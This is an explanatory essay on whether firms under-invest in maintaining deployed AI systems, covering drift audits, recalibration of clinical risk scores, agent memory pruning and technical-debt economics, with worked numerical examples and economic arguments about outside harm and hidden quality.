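# Do firms have an incentive to put off maintenance of deployed AI systems?

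## What upkeep does a deployed AI system need?

Upkeep is recurring work that keeps a deployed AI system accurate and safe without adding features. A system is deployed once an organisation relies on it for real work. The firm that supplies the system is the provider, and the organisation that puts it to use is the deployer; sometimes one firm is both. After launch, someone has to keep checking whether the system still behaves as it did in testing, correct outdated risk estimates, and clear old notes out of its memory. Customers rarely see this work and firms can easily postpone it, so the economics of postponed work in software might predict that firms will skimp on it.

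Two examples show what upkeep involves. The first is a hospital risk score, a formula that estimates a patient's probability of emergency admission within 90 days from their age, diagnoses, laboratory results and past admissions. Nurses phone patients whose risk is above a cut-off. The second is a shop's customer-service agent, a program built on a large language model (the kind of text-producing model behind chatbots). It answers questions, issues refunds and keeps notes from one conversation to the next.

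Much of what a firm spends on such systems is not upkeep, so a firm can spend heavily on them and still do no upkeep. Servers are a running cost, and so is a live filter that screens each answer before the customer sees it. Teaching the agent to handle orders in Spanish is a new feature. Restoring the service after a crash is emergency repair. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, similarly separates "functionality" monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, from "operational" monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers a steady service. Correcting the risk score on schedule is upkeep, but correcting it in a hurry after a patient comes to harm is emergency repair.

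### Why an untouched system gets worse

Drift is change over time in an AI system's inputs, surroundings or behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three forms of drift for predictive models in medicine. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their link to the outcome stays the same, as when a hospital takes over a clinic with older patients. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. In concept drift, the link between inputs and outcome changes, as when a new treatment allows patients to stay at home whose laboratory results would once have led to hospital admission.

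The US Veterans Health Administration has a score much like the one in the example. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) recomputed it for each year from 2016 to 2020 with its original coefficients, for more than five million veterans a year. The average predicted risk was 3.7% in both 2016 and 2020, but the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, that share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and the paper estimates that false positives increased by 18,288. The study found no significant drift on any measure between 2016 and 2018; the decline in performance came with the pandemic. Drift isn't always steady, so a model's age is a poor guide to how far it has drifted.

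The customer-service agent can change in more ways. Its provider may update the underlying model, the shop may reword the standing instructions, and someone may revise the documents it draws its answers from. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that any of these can alter behaviour with no visible change to the deployer's own code. Provider updates are especially awkward because they can arrive without a new version number. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) tried a set of coding tasks on several Claude models. A database function from one model passed every test one day and failed a safety check the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the provider, but the difference could also be chance, since these models give varying answers to the same request. A deployer can hardly tell which from outside.

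### The drift audit

A drift audit is a scheduled check for drift against an earlier baseline. For the hospital score, the baseline is a stored sample of patient records from around launch that include each patient's inputs, the risk the formula calculated, and what happened to the patient over the next 90 days. A year later, staff draw a new sample of the same kind and compare the two.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing separately whether the patients have changed and whether the score has got worse. For the second test, let M₀ be performance at baseline, M₁ current performance, and τ the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. Staff assume that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ unless a test statistic computed from the baseline and current samples exceeds a critical value. The critical value limits how often chance differences between the samples cause a false alarm, while τ is a clinical judgement about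 how much decline matters. If the alarm is real, staff look for the groups of patients most affected, collect fresh outcomes for them and correct the model.

An agent has no single accuracy figure to track. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a simple measure, the share of requests whose outcome changes from one version to the next. The possible outcomes are to answer, abstain, pass the matter to a human or take an action. Suppose a shop reruns the same 1,000 old requests after every update. If 40 now end differently, the measure is 0.04. A person then has to read those 40 cases to see whether the changes are improvements or errors. The measure misses changes within an answer. An agent that used to quote a 30-day return period and now quotes 14 days has "answered" both times, so someone must score correctness as well. Because customers' questions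 change, the shop also needs to test new requests alongside the fixed set.

Chishti and colleagues want the deployer to write down beforehand how much change is too much in each category, so that a good average cannot hide a serious failure. For a coding assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, perfect formatting of structured output and no security violations. If the system breaches a threshold, the deployer follows a set response, such as rewording the instructions or switching to a fallback. They concede that the thresholds in their own trial were based on intuition. Some of their prompts also passed on one run and failed on another, so an audit has to repeat each request several times, which adds to its cost.

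### Recalibration

A risk score can lose calibration and still rank patients correctly. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the hospital score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients scored at 20% risk should have the event. Suppose that after drift only 12 do. Chance alone could occasionally produce that gap, since the standard deviation for 100 patients is 4, so real checks use many more patients. Patients scored at 20% may still fare worse than those scored at 10%. But if nurses phone everyone scored above 15%, they will phone these 100 patients, whose actual risk is 12%, and have less time for others.

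EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, overestimated that risk by a growing margin in Britain and Ireland. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites data on 317,292 operations there between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while deaths had fallen to 2.8%. The score's ability to tell higher-risk from lower-risk patients showed no systematic decline over that period, so a hospital that tracked only how well the score ranked patients would not have noticed the problem.

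Recalibration means adjusting a model so that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies again. The simplest version changes only the intercept, which multiplies every patient's odds (the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event) by the same factor. In the example, the predicted risk of 20% means odds of 0.25 and the observed 12% means odds of about 0.136, so the factor is 0.545. This adjustment lowers a predicted risk of 20% to 12%, 50% to about 35%, and 10% to about 6%, without changing how patients rank by risk. For worse miscalibration, *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer blood tests, describes also adjusting the slope, which corrects risks that are too extreme or too bunched together, or re-estimating some or all of the model's coefficients.

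All of these repairs need fresh outcome data, and the more extensive ones need more of it. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (2026), Ma, Jia and Zhang took a score built on a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it unchanged to later surveys through 2023. It kept its ability to rank students by risk but overstated average risk in three of the four later surveys. The intercept adjustment met their standard of close calibration in 76 to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 new outcomes, and in 92 to 100% with 2,000. With only 250, re-estimating the whole model made its ranking worse, and the intercept adjustment beat it in all 50 paired runs. The data are survey answers rather than hospital records, and the calibration standard has no clinical validation, but the finding that a poorly chosen repair can make a model worse probably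 applies elsewhere. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* gives an example of routine maintenance in QRISK, a British score for cardiovascular risk that its developers update every year.

Recalibration has limits. The Veterans' score converts probabilities into percentiles, and several offices act on the top tenth, so shifting the intercept would correct the probabilities but flag the same people. Van Calster and colleagues raise a worse problem. If the nurses' calls prompted by the score prevent admissions, they partly explain why there were 12 events instead of 20. A hospital that recalibrates downward on that evidence may stop phoning the patients whom the calls were protecting.

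### Pruning and consolidating an agent's memory

Unlike the risk score, the customer-service agent has a memory that needs upkeep. This memory is a store of notes outside the language model. For each request, the software finds the most similar notes and passes them to the model with the request. Many such systems only add notes. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (Orogat, 2026) follows one such system for three weeks. In the first week, someone records a project deadline of March 15. A week later, the deadline moves to April 20, but the system keeps both notes, so a question about the deadline may retrieve either. By the last week, the store is full and the software deletes entries by age, which removes the deadline but keeps a note about lunch preferences.

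In the shop, the outdated note might be about a returns policy or a delivery address. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that models are unreliable at working out which note is current. It tests them on facts that become outdated without anyone saying so, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The best model tested in spring 2026 scored 55.2% overall. Models often accepted questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true.

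Someone therefore has to clean up the agent's stored memory, or build software that does. Memory pruning means deleting stale, duplicate or harmful entries. Consolidation means condensing many stored episodes into fewer general notes or rules. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose records of hundreds of returns condense into one rule, that customers who received damaged items within seven days qualify for express replacement. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) combines pruning and consolidation in a cycle that runs after every ten tasks and whenever failures spike. The software groups recent failures, writes one short rule for each group, and deletes the episodes behind it. Rules then lose weight over time unless new experience confirms them.

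*From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that consolidating an agent's memory can lose details, the order of events, or conditions that a later task will need. Du gives a hypothetical example in which an agent is told on its first day never to call the production database directly. The instruction survives one round of summarising but is gone by the third. A consolidated rule can also go out of date. If the shop changes its replacement policy, the seven-day rule will be wrong, and it will affect more cases than any single note would have.

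### Why neglect is often silent

An AI system that has missed its upkeep keeps giving prompt, plausible answers, so the problem is harder to notice than a server failure, which customers complain about within minutes. *AI Assurance* (2026) describes a travel assistant instructed to list non-stop flights first. After a quiet model update, it sometimes ignores that instruction. No error appears, satisfaction scores start to dip, and the problem goes on for weeks before anyone spots the pattern. Monitoring tools that track only errors and slow responses cannot catch this. Memory faults are also hard to detect. Du notes that when software evicts the wrong record, the answer is slightly worse and nothing is logged.

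The surest check is to compare predictions with what happened, but that information comes late. The hospital waits 90 days for it. In fraud detection and credit scoring, true outcomes arrive weeks to months after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). Watching the inputs in the meantime helps with some kinds of drift, but if only the link between inputs and outcomes has changed, the inputs look normal. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), the share of a classifier's alarms that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while none of the monitors working without outcomes gave a reliable signal. A monitor that used outcomes fired soon after the decline began if it received them instantly. With delays of months to years, which the paper treats as realistic for mental-health outcomes, it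 never fired before the run ended. The shop may never learn the outcome, since a customer who gets a wrong answer about returns can buy elsewhere next time.

### Debt, deferral and under-maintenance

Software engineers call costs that build up in this way technical debt. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham reported on a system for managing cash investments and wrote that "shipping first time code is like going into debt" (Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*). He argued that a little debt speeds up development if a rewrite soon repays it, but that never repaying it is dangerous. The term has since come to mean the future cost that a shortcut, or postponed work on a system, creates. The principal is the cost of doing the postponed work, and the interest is the recurring cost of leaving it undone. *Technical Debt* (2019), an essay by the programmer Martin Fowler,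 gives an example in which a new feature takes six days in messy code and would take four in clean code, so the interest is two days per feature. Cleaning up the code takes five days. Doing so first would take longer if the firm adds only one feature (nine days rather than six), but would save a day if it adds three (17 days rather than 18).

Fowler adds that messy code incurs interest only when somebody has to change it, so a messy part that nobody touches can stay as it is. A drifting risk score, by contrast, incurs interest every time a nurse acts on a wrong number, even if no engineer touches the code. The principal is the cost of collecting perhaps a thousand new outcomes and adjusting the formula.

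Deferral means knowingly postponing a piece of upkeep or never doing it, and it can be sensible. A hospital that skipped recalibrating the Veterans' score between 2016 and 2018 would have lost little, because there was no significant drift to correct. Ma and colleagues cite a study of about 13.1 million later visits in which rebuilding a suicide-risk model every year brought no consistent advantage. Under-maintenance means deferring more upkeep than would be best once the effects on everyone, including outsiders such as patients, are counted. Evidence that firms put off audits establishes only deferral. Establishing under-maintenance requires evidence that the work they put off was worth more, to everyone it affected, than it would have cost to do.

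## When does technical-debt economics say to put work off?

Judging whether a firm defers too much maintenance requires knowing how much deferral makes sense for a firm that bears every cost itself. Models of technical debt can be used to work this out by comparing the cost of doing a piece of work now with the likely later cost of leaving it undone.

### When a shortcut is worth taking

A firm may never have to repay a technical debt, because the product may fail first or nobody may ever need to change the flawed part. Schmid (2013), in *A formal approach to technical debt decision making*, built this possibility into the sums. A quick version of a product costs C_s, and with probability p the firm later has to spend a further D to put it right. A robust version costs C_r and needs no such repair. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, condense the idea into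 one comparison, under which the quick version is the better choice if

C_s + pD < C_r

Suppose a firm wants to try out a risk score for a new group of patients. The robust version costs $100,000. The quick one costs $60,000 but would need another $80,000 of work before hospitals could rely on it. If the trial has a 30% chance of success, the quick version's expected cost is $60,000 + 0.3 × $80,000 = $84,000, so the firm should build the quick version.

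Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari add discounting and salvage, meaning whatever the firm can reuse from a product that fails. Their rule is to build the quick version only if

C_r − C_s > δ[pD + (1 − p)ΔΠ]

The left side is the money the shortcut saves today. On the right, δ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar paid next period. p is the probability that the trial shows the product to be worth continuing, and D is the cost of then making the quick version fit for wider use. ΔΠ is the salvage difference, meaning how much more the firm could reuse from the robust version than from the quick one if the trial fails. The rule comes from subtracting one version's value from the other's. Both versions earn the same revenue if the trial succeeds, so revenue cancels out and only the repair and the salvage remain.

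Salvage can reverse the decision. If the robust code would be worth $30,000 more to the firm's next project, and the firm does not discount, the right side is 0.3 × $80,000 + 0.7 × $30,000 = $45,000. That is more than the $40,000 the shortcut saves, so the firm should build the robust version. Salvage lowers the chance of success below which the shortcut is the better choice from 50% to 20%.

Software firms often reason that the less sure they are that a product will succeed, the less care they should put into building it. The rule supports this reasoning when failure ends the project, but not always when failure leads to a revised product that reuses the old parts. As the chance of success, p, approaches zero, the advantage of the shortcut approaches (C_r − C_s) − δΔΠ, which is negative if the salvage difference is large enough. In one of the paper's examples, where the salvage difference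 is 1.3 times the saving, the robust version is the better choice at any chance of success below about 19%, however cheap the later repair is. The paper is theoretical, with illustrative numbers and no empirical results.

### When to repay

Upkeep decisions come later, when the system exists and the firm can do the postponed work now or wait. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari model a firm that runs a series of trials and revises its estimate of success after each one. It can abandon the product, commit to it at full scale, or run another trial. It has to repay its accumulated debt only if it commits, so a dollar of promised repayment costs it less than a dollar today. That lower cost, which they call the shadow price, φ, is the probability that the firm ever commits, discounted for the time until it does. In their illustrative calibration, φ is about 0.23 when the firm gives the product a 30%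 chance of success, so waiting gains the firm 1 − φ, or about 77 cents per dollar of debt.

Waiting has a price if the debt carries interest. Let ρ be the interest per period on each dollar of debt, and N the expected number of periods, suitably discounted, for which the firm would otherwise hold the debt. Early repayment pays only if

ρN > 1 − φ

A firm that gains 77 cents by waiting and pays 5 cents of interest per period should repay early only if it would otherwise hold the debt for more than about 15 periods. With no interest, the firm never gains by repaying before it commits.

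In a mature product, survival is nearly certain and φ is close to 1, so waiting gains the firm almost nothing and even modest interest justifies prompt repair. This argument assumes that the firm must eventually repay, as it must when messy code blocks a feature it needs. That assumption can fail for AI systems already in use. A hospital can run a drifted risk score until it buys a new one and never pay for recalibration. In that case φ is zero, and repair makes sense only if the interest exceeds the whole principal. Skipped recalibrations also do not accumulate. If a hospital misses two annual recalibrations, it needs only a single adjustment on current data in the third year.

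Drift is also more likely than messy code to cost money. Researchers call the chance that a debt ever causes extra work its interest probability. *Establishing a Framework for Managing Interest in Technical Debt* (Ampatzoglou, Ampatzoglou and colleagues) reviewed 29 studies and found that only about 28% allow for this uncertainty. For a badly drifted score in daily use, the interest probability is close to one.

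Calling this technical debt stretches the term. According to *Quantifying Technical Debt* (Perera, Tempero and colleagues, 2023), researchers at a 2016 seminar agreed on a definition that confines the effects of technical debt to "internal system qualities, primarily maintainability and evolvability", but a wrong risk estimate is a fault in what the system delivers. Schmid (2013), in *On the limits of the technical debt metaphor*, warned that pushing the metaphor too far can sidetrack research. The arithmetic of principal and interest still applies to drift, but Fowler's advice to leave untouched code alone does not.

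### How long the system will last

A hypothetical hospital company built its own risk score and bears every cost of its errors. The score has drifted. Recalibrating it would cost $60,000, mostly for collecting and checking fresh outcomes, and would last until the company replaces the score. Leaving it alone would cost the company $5,000 a month, undiscounted, in calls to the wrong patients.

If replacement is due in 10 months, recalibration saves $50,000, less than its $60,000 cost, so the company defers. At 15 months the saving is $75,000, and the company recalibrates. The break-even point is 12 months. This is the repayment rule with φ at zero. Here ρ is $5,000 divided by $60,000, or one-twelfth per month, so ρN exceeds 1 once N exceeds 12.

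*Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a literature review, traces the same comparison to the software researcher Carolyn Seaman and colleagues, who held that a firm should repay when the principal is below the total interest. The review adds that firms seldom know when they will retire a system, so they count interest up to a chosen date. It considers a date before the end of the system's life the safe choice. An early date is safe in that the firm won't pay for a repair it turns out not to need, but it leaves out part of the interest and so favours deferral.

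Replacement dates also slip. Suppose the company expects a new score in 10 months, but after 10 months the new score is still 10 months away. Deferral looks cheaper both times, because waiting would lose the company $50,000 and recalibrating would cost $60,000. Yet after 20 months the company has lost $100,000 to avoid spending $60,000. If it had given even odds to 10 and 20 months at the start, it would have expected 15 months of interest, or $75,000, and recalibrated.

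Delaying a repair can even make it no longer worthwhile. With 15 months left, recalibration gains the company $15,000, but each month of delay reduces that gain by $5,000. After three months the gain is gone, and a manager who considers only future costs will rightly leave the score alone. An outsider reviewing the decision then would find it sound, although the company should have acted earlier.

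The repair may not last. If the score drifts again after six months, recalibration saves at most $30,000 and never recovers its cost, however long the company keeps the system. A cheaper repair, such as a simple intercept adjustment, would pay for itself in two months if it cost $10,000. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari expect AI coding tools to make early repayment generally more attractive by lowering the cost of reworking software. The effect is probably smaller for recalibration, since much of the expense comes from gathering outcomes.

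Ampatzoglou (2021) similarly concludes in *Economics-driven Technical Debt Management* that managing technical debt may be an unnecessary overhead for ordinary software with a short projected life.

### Strategic, toxic and epistemic debt

So far the interest has been a known monthly sum. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari instead sort debts by when they cost money, and ask whether the firm would still have paid any of the cost if the venture failed tomorrow. Debt is strategic if the firm takes it on deliberately and pays only if the product succeeds. For example, a trial program that can serve only one customer organisation never has to be rewritten if the trial fails. Debt is toxic if it imposes expected costs for as long as the firm holds it, whether or not the product succeeds, as with an unpatched security hole or a database without backups. Epistemic debt is a shortcut that damages the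 measurements the firm would use to detect problems, such as launching a product without recording how customers use it.

By this test, skipping the recalibration of a score in use creates toxic debt. The nurses' wasted calls cost money every month, and the hospital can't recover that money by abandoning the score later. Skipping the recalibration of a score on trial creates strategic debt, as long as the score runs in the background and no nurse makes calls based on it. Its errors harm no one yet, and if the hospital rejects the score, nobody needs to correct them. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari recommend reclassifying a debt once another part of the system depends on it, because trial code often ends up in real use without anyone having decided that it should.

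A skipped drift audit is epistemic debt. In the epistemic-debt model, a trial is informative if a good product is more likely to pass it than a bad one. A hospital that never compares a score's predictions with outcomes can hardly tell whether the score has drifted. The model concerns trials of new products, so applying it to a system in routine use extends it, but the logic is the same.

Neglected memory can include several kinds of debt. At least while an agent is on trial, disorder in its notes is strategic debt if it only makes a later redesign harder. A stale delivery address is toxic debt, since the agent may act on it at any time. Notes can also resemble what Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call contagious debt, where repair becomes more costly as other parts of the system come to rely on a flawed part. If the shop's agent condenses ten stale notes into a general rule and later writes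 new notes that rely on the rule, deleting the original ten no longer solves the problem. The paper discusses contagion only informally and does not include it in the equations.

A firm can do better by carrying "toxic" debt when the expected loss is smaller than the saving from the shortcut. Let λ be the chance per period of some harmful event and L the loss if it happens, so the expected loss per period is λL. If λL is at least as large as the saving, the firm should never take the shortcut. Suppose a stale note has a 2% chance each month of causing a wrong payment that costs the shop $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000 a month. If pruning costs $800 a month, the shop should prune, but if it costs $1,500, the shop does better to carry the risk.

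The paper's more general result is that a product with a hazard is never better than an identical product at the same price without it, but removing a hazard usually costs money. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari claimed in an earlier draft that toxic shortcuts always lose to the robust build, then withdrew the claim after numerical checks. With a 15% hazard per period and a short horizon, the toxic version beat the robust one in 7 to 18% of the situations they computed. So even a toxic debt can be worth carrying for a while if the firm itself bears the loss.

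### What an audit is worth

Now suppose that the hospital company does not know whether its score has drifted. An audit costs $6,000 and, for simplicity, is always accurate. Let q be the probability of drift. With 15 months left, doing nothing has an expected cost of $75,000 × q. Auditing, and recalibrating only if there is drift, has an expected cost of $6,000 + $60,000 × q. Auditing is therefore cheaper than doing nothing only if $15,000 × q exceeds $6,000, which requires a probability of drift above 40%. Above 90%, it is cheapest to skip the audit and recalibrate at once.

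With 10 months left, the audit is worth nothing because its result would not change what the company does. Even if the audit found drift, the company would not spend $60,000 to save $50,000. The table gives the figures for other dates.

| Months to replacement | Cost of leaving drift alone | Gain from repairing known drift | Chance of drift above which the audit beats doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
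| 10 | $50,000 | none | never |
| 13 | $65,000 | $5,000 | never |
| 15 | $75,000 | $15,000 | 40% |
| 18 | $90,000 | $30,000 | 20% |
| 24 | $120,000 | $60,000 | 10% |

At 13 months, the company would repair drift that it knew about but would not pay to look for it. Finding drift would gain it only $5,000, which is less than the audit costs. An audit saves money only if it leads to a repair, so audits stop being worthwhile while some repairs still are.

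Real audits are imperfect, which raises the threshold further. Suppose the audit catches 80% of real drift and raises a false alarm for 5% of sound systems, and the company recalibrates after every alarm. With 15 months left, the audit then beats doing nothing only if the chance of drift exceeds 60%. A second check before recalibrating would avoid some of the unnecessary $60,000 repairs, but it would add a cost of its own.

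Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari argue that measurement is the one part of a trial where a firm should never take a shortcut. The 10-month case is an exception. Their model implies that better information is never worth less than worse information, but the two are worth the same when no decision depends on the improvement, so the firm shouldn't pay extra for it.

That exception makes the strong assumption that the company already knows what drift would cost. Suppose instead that drift costs $2,500 a month in four cases out of five and $15,000 a month in the fifth. The average is still $5,000. With 10 months left, the company would leave mild drift alone, but severe drift would cost it $150,000, so repairing that would gain a net $90,000. If q is the chance of drift, an audit that measures the severity has an expected value of q × 0.2 × $90,000, or $18,000 × q, and pays if q exceeds one-third.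 A manager who plans on the average cost would wrongly cancel this audit. How much a firm should spend looking for drift depends largely on how bad it thinks the rare severe case could be, and without past audits it has little evidence on that.

### Scarce staff and recurring costs

Even a repair that more than pays for itself may have to wait. Colla (2026), in *A Preliminary Model for Managing Technical Debt in an Agile Environment*, studies a software team that works in short fixed periods, called sprints, and divides its time between new features and repairs. Debt slows the team down. If V₀ is the amount of work it could do per sprint without debt, D its current debt, and γ the sensitivity of its speed to debt, the team's actual capacity is

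V = V₀ / (1 + γD)

New features and repairs both create some debt through defects. If D is current debt, N the work on features and R the work on repairs, next period's debt is D + αN − (1 − β)R, or zero if that is negative. Here α is the debt created per unit of new work, and β is the share of repair effort that fails to reduce debt.

A team with V₀ = 20, γ = 0.01 and a debt of 25 units can do 16 units of work. If it repays as fast as possible, it spends the whole sprint on repairs and delivers no features. With α and β both at 0.2, it could keep its debt constant by spending 20% of its time on repairs. Colla concludes that the fastest repayment is not necessarily best, since customers may value the delayed features more than the speed the team regains. He proposes dividing the team's time between features and repairs in proportion to the marginal value of each. This is a sensible rule of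 thumb, but he does not show that it gives the best possible split.

A staff shortage changes the hospital company's break-even date. Suppose its data team has time for only one job this quarter, and a new feature would bring in $30,000 more than it costs. Recalibration is then the better choice only if it would bring in over $30,000 more than it costs, which requires replacement to be more than 18 months away instead of 12. If the company can hire a contractor, the threshold is 12 months again.

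Colla's equation for the team's speed does not fit drift well, because a drifted score does not slow the team's developers. A team that judges its debt by its own speed would see no interest on that debt. Colla also says political pressure and short-term incentives may lead real organisations to depart from the model, which he offers as a standard for judging decisions, not a prediction of them.

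Some of the work also never ends. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) separates two costs of running AI agents. Agentic technical debt is a stock that builds up through hasty choices about instructions, tools, memory or monitoring. "Stochastic tax" is the recurring cost of keeping a system with variable behaviour within acceptable limits, including testing, monitoring, retries and human review. Paying off the debt ends the interest on it, but some of the tax remains.

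They score each component of the debt, such as memory, from 0 (well controlled) to 1 (severe). With a, b and c standing for the equation's three constants, next period's score is

(1 − aR)d + bXQ(1 − G) + cVE

and the model cuts off any result outside the range from 0 to 1. In the first term, d is the current score and R the effort spent on repair. The second is debt from the firm's own changes: X is the pressure to make changes, Q the share of them made as quick patches, and G the quality of controls such as tests and clear ownership. The third is debt from outside, where V is how much the underlying platform changes and E how exposed the firm is to it.

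Suppose the shop's memory score is 0.30, its own changes add 0.03 in a month, and updates by the model's provider add 0.04. Without repair, the score rises to 0.37. A moderate effort that removes a fifth of the existing debt, or 0.06, still leaves the score at 0.31, slightly worse than before. Even if the shop stops changing anything, the provider's updates still add 0.04, so the debt can grow without any new shortcut. The equation probably understates the problem because it has no term for changes among the customers, such as a new address.

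Hydari and colleagues give the example of an agent that processes 10,000 invoices a month, using numbers they chose to be plausible and did not estimate from data. At a debt score of 0.10, the tax is $0.75 per invoice. If debt builds up to 0.58 over a year, the tax rises to $1.07, compared with $0.69 if the firm has cleared the debt. By the end of the year, the difference is about $3,800 a month, not counting the cost of the extra repair work. At 1,000 invoices a month, the tax is $1.81 per invoice even with low debt, because the fixed costs of testing and monitoring are spread over fewer invoices.

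Under this scheme, a drift audit counts as part of the tax, while pruning counts as repair of the debt. A firm that stops its audits therefore lowers its measured tax immediately. The damage belongs in the score for monitoring debt, but that score rises only if someone still assesses the debt.

### What the theory predicts

If a firm bears every cost of its AI systems, with none falling on patients or other outsiders, these models predict that it will put off only some maintenance. It should put off upkeep first on systems near replacement, and on small ones, where an audit costs about as much as on a large system but protects fewer decisions. It should put off audits sooner than repairs of known faults, and expensive recalibration sooner than cheap adjustments. It should still recalibrate a widely used score that has clearly drifted and has years left to run, unless the staff have more valuable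 work to do. If the firm also judged the costs correctly, none of this deferral would be under-maintenance.

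## Why might firms put off more than they should?

The economics of debt predicts under-maintenance only with a further assumption. The harm may fall on outsiders, buyers may be unable to see how well a system is maintained, staff and managers may gain from neglecting maintenance, or the firm may be too poor to pay for a disaster.

### Harm to outsiders

The hospital company with the drifted risk score loses $5,000 a month from the drift and will replace the score in 10 months, so it declines to spend $60,000 on recalibration. Suppose the drift also costs patients, their families and their insurers $15,000 a month, because patients whom the nurses should have phoned end up in hospital. Recalibration would then save $200,000 over the 10 months, but only $50,000 of that would go to the company. So it still declines, and everyone together is $140,000 worse off than if it had recalibrated.

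Recalibrating pays off for the company only if replacement is more than 12 months away, but when everyone's losses are counted, it is worth doing if replacement is more than 3 months away. The harm to others therefore leads to under-maintenance only when replacement is between 3 and 12 months away. If replacement is further away, the company recalibrates to stop its own losses, and patients benefit too.

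Recalibration costs the company $10,000 more than it saves, and the outside harm comes to $150,000, so the company would do the work if it bore more than about 7% of that harm, or $1,000 a month. One lawsuit or lost contract could cost it that much, which is a good reason to doubt that outside harm often decides whether a firm puts off maintenance. But the share is low because, with 10 months left, the company is close to its break-even point. With six months left it would have to bear a third of the outside harm, and with four months left two-thirds.

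Firms need a stronger incentive to look for faults than to repair ones they know about, so pressure that gets them to make repairs may be too weak to get them to audit. In the earlier example, a $6,000 audit is available with 10 months left and a 20% chance that the score has drifted. Counting everyone's costs, the audit is well worth doing, as it would be at any chance of drift above about 4%. But a firm that bears only 7% of the outside harm gains almost nothing from finding drift, so it won't pay for the audit. It would have to bear about 27% of that harm before the audit was worth the price to it.

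A system failure doesn't show whether deferring maintenance was a mistake. *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) describes the collapse of CalMail, the email system of the University of California, Berkeley, in November 2011. The university's chief information officer had decided not to spend $1 million on an upgrade that would be used for only 12 months before a planned move to new technology. Then two disks failed soon after each other during unusually heavy use. Allman calls the decision a bad gamble, but one taken knowingly, and thinks it would probably have saved the $1 million if the system had lasted the year. Whether it was under-maintenance depends on how likely such a failure looked beforehand and how much it would harm the people who needed their email.

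A better test would compare systems with similar upkeep costs and similar time left in service. If firms put off more maintenance when others bear the harm, the test should show banks auditing fraud detectors, whose misses cost the bank money, more often than hospitals audit scores whose errors harm patients. The difference should be large for systems that will be retired within a few months and small for those that will stay in service for years.

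### Upkeep that buyers cannot see

Many hospitals buy risk scores from a provider. They would presumably pay extra for a score that the provider keeps accurate, if they could tell which one it was.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when only sellers know the quality of what they sell. In his example, used cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality up to p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

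The quality of Akerlof's cars is fixed, but his reasoning about incentives also applies to providers, who choose how much upkeep to do. If buyers judge by the average, most of the return to good quality goes to the other sellers. For example, ten providers of equal size that hospitals cannot tell apart might all charge the same price, which reflects average quality. If one of them spends $60,000 on upkeep worth $200,000 to its customers, the average rises by $20,000 and so does everyone's price. That provider loses $40,000, and its nine rivals gain $180,000 in total. If all ten did the work, each would gain $140,000.

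Allman describes something similar in ordinary software. He writes that customers usually buy features, so marketing departments push engineers towards the next one and see time spent cleaning up a working system as an unnecessary cost. Customers who commission their own software generally have more control over this than those who buy it off the shelf.

Akerlof lists several ways markets get around the problem. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. He suggests that restaurant chains do well beside highways because travellers know the chain but not the local restaurants. Similarly, a provider that has sold to the same hospitals for ten years could lose a good deal of future business by putting off maintenance.

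Reputation gives providers a reason to maintain their systems only if customers eventually find out what they bought. A car owner learns within months whether the car is reliable, but a hospital or a shop may never notice that its AI system has drifted. Reputation probably does a lot to prevent outages and obvious errors, but much less to prevent drift that customers don't notice. If so, providers are likely to do more maintenance for customers who run their own checks, or whose contracts set a calibration standard, than for customers who pay the same price but never check.

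### Staff paid for what their employer can measure

A firm may want upkeep done and still not get it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a worker who divides attention between producing output, which the employer can measure, and looking after the equipment, which it can't. The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and finds both tasks equally tiring. On a flat wage, the worker doesn't mind how they split their time, so they follow the employer's wishes. If the employer offers even a small bonus for output, the worker puts all their attention into output, because caring for the equipment earns nothing. A firm that needs both therefore does best to pay no bonus. The result is this extreme only because the two tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker; otherwise, a bonus would draw away only some of the care.

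When a team runs an AI system, its work on shipping features is easy to measure, but much of the upkeep is hard to measure. The delay before neglected upkeep causes problems makes this worse. Allman notes that firms reward developers more for speed than for code that is easy to maintain, and that the developers may have changed project or company before the problems appear.

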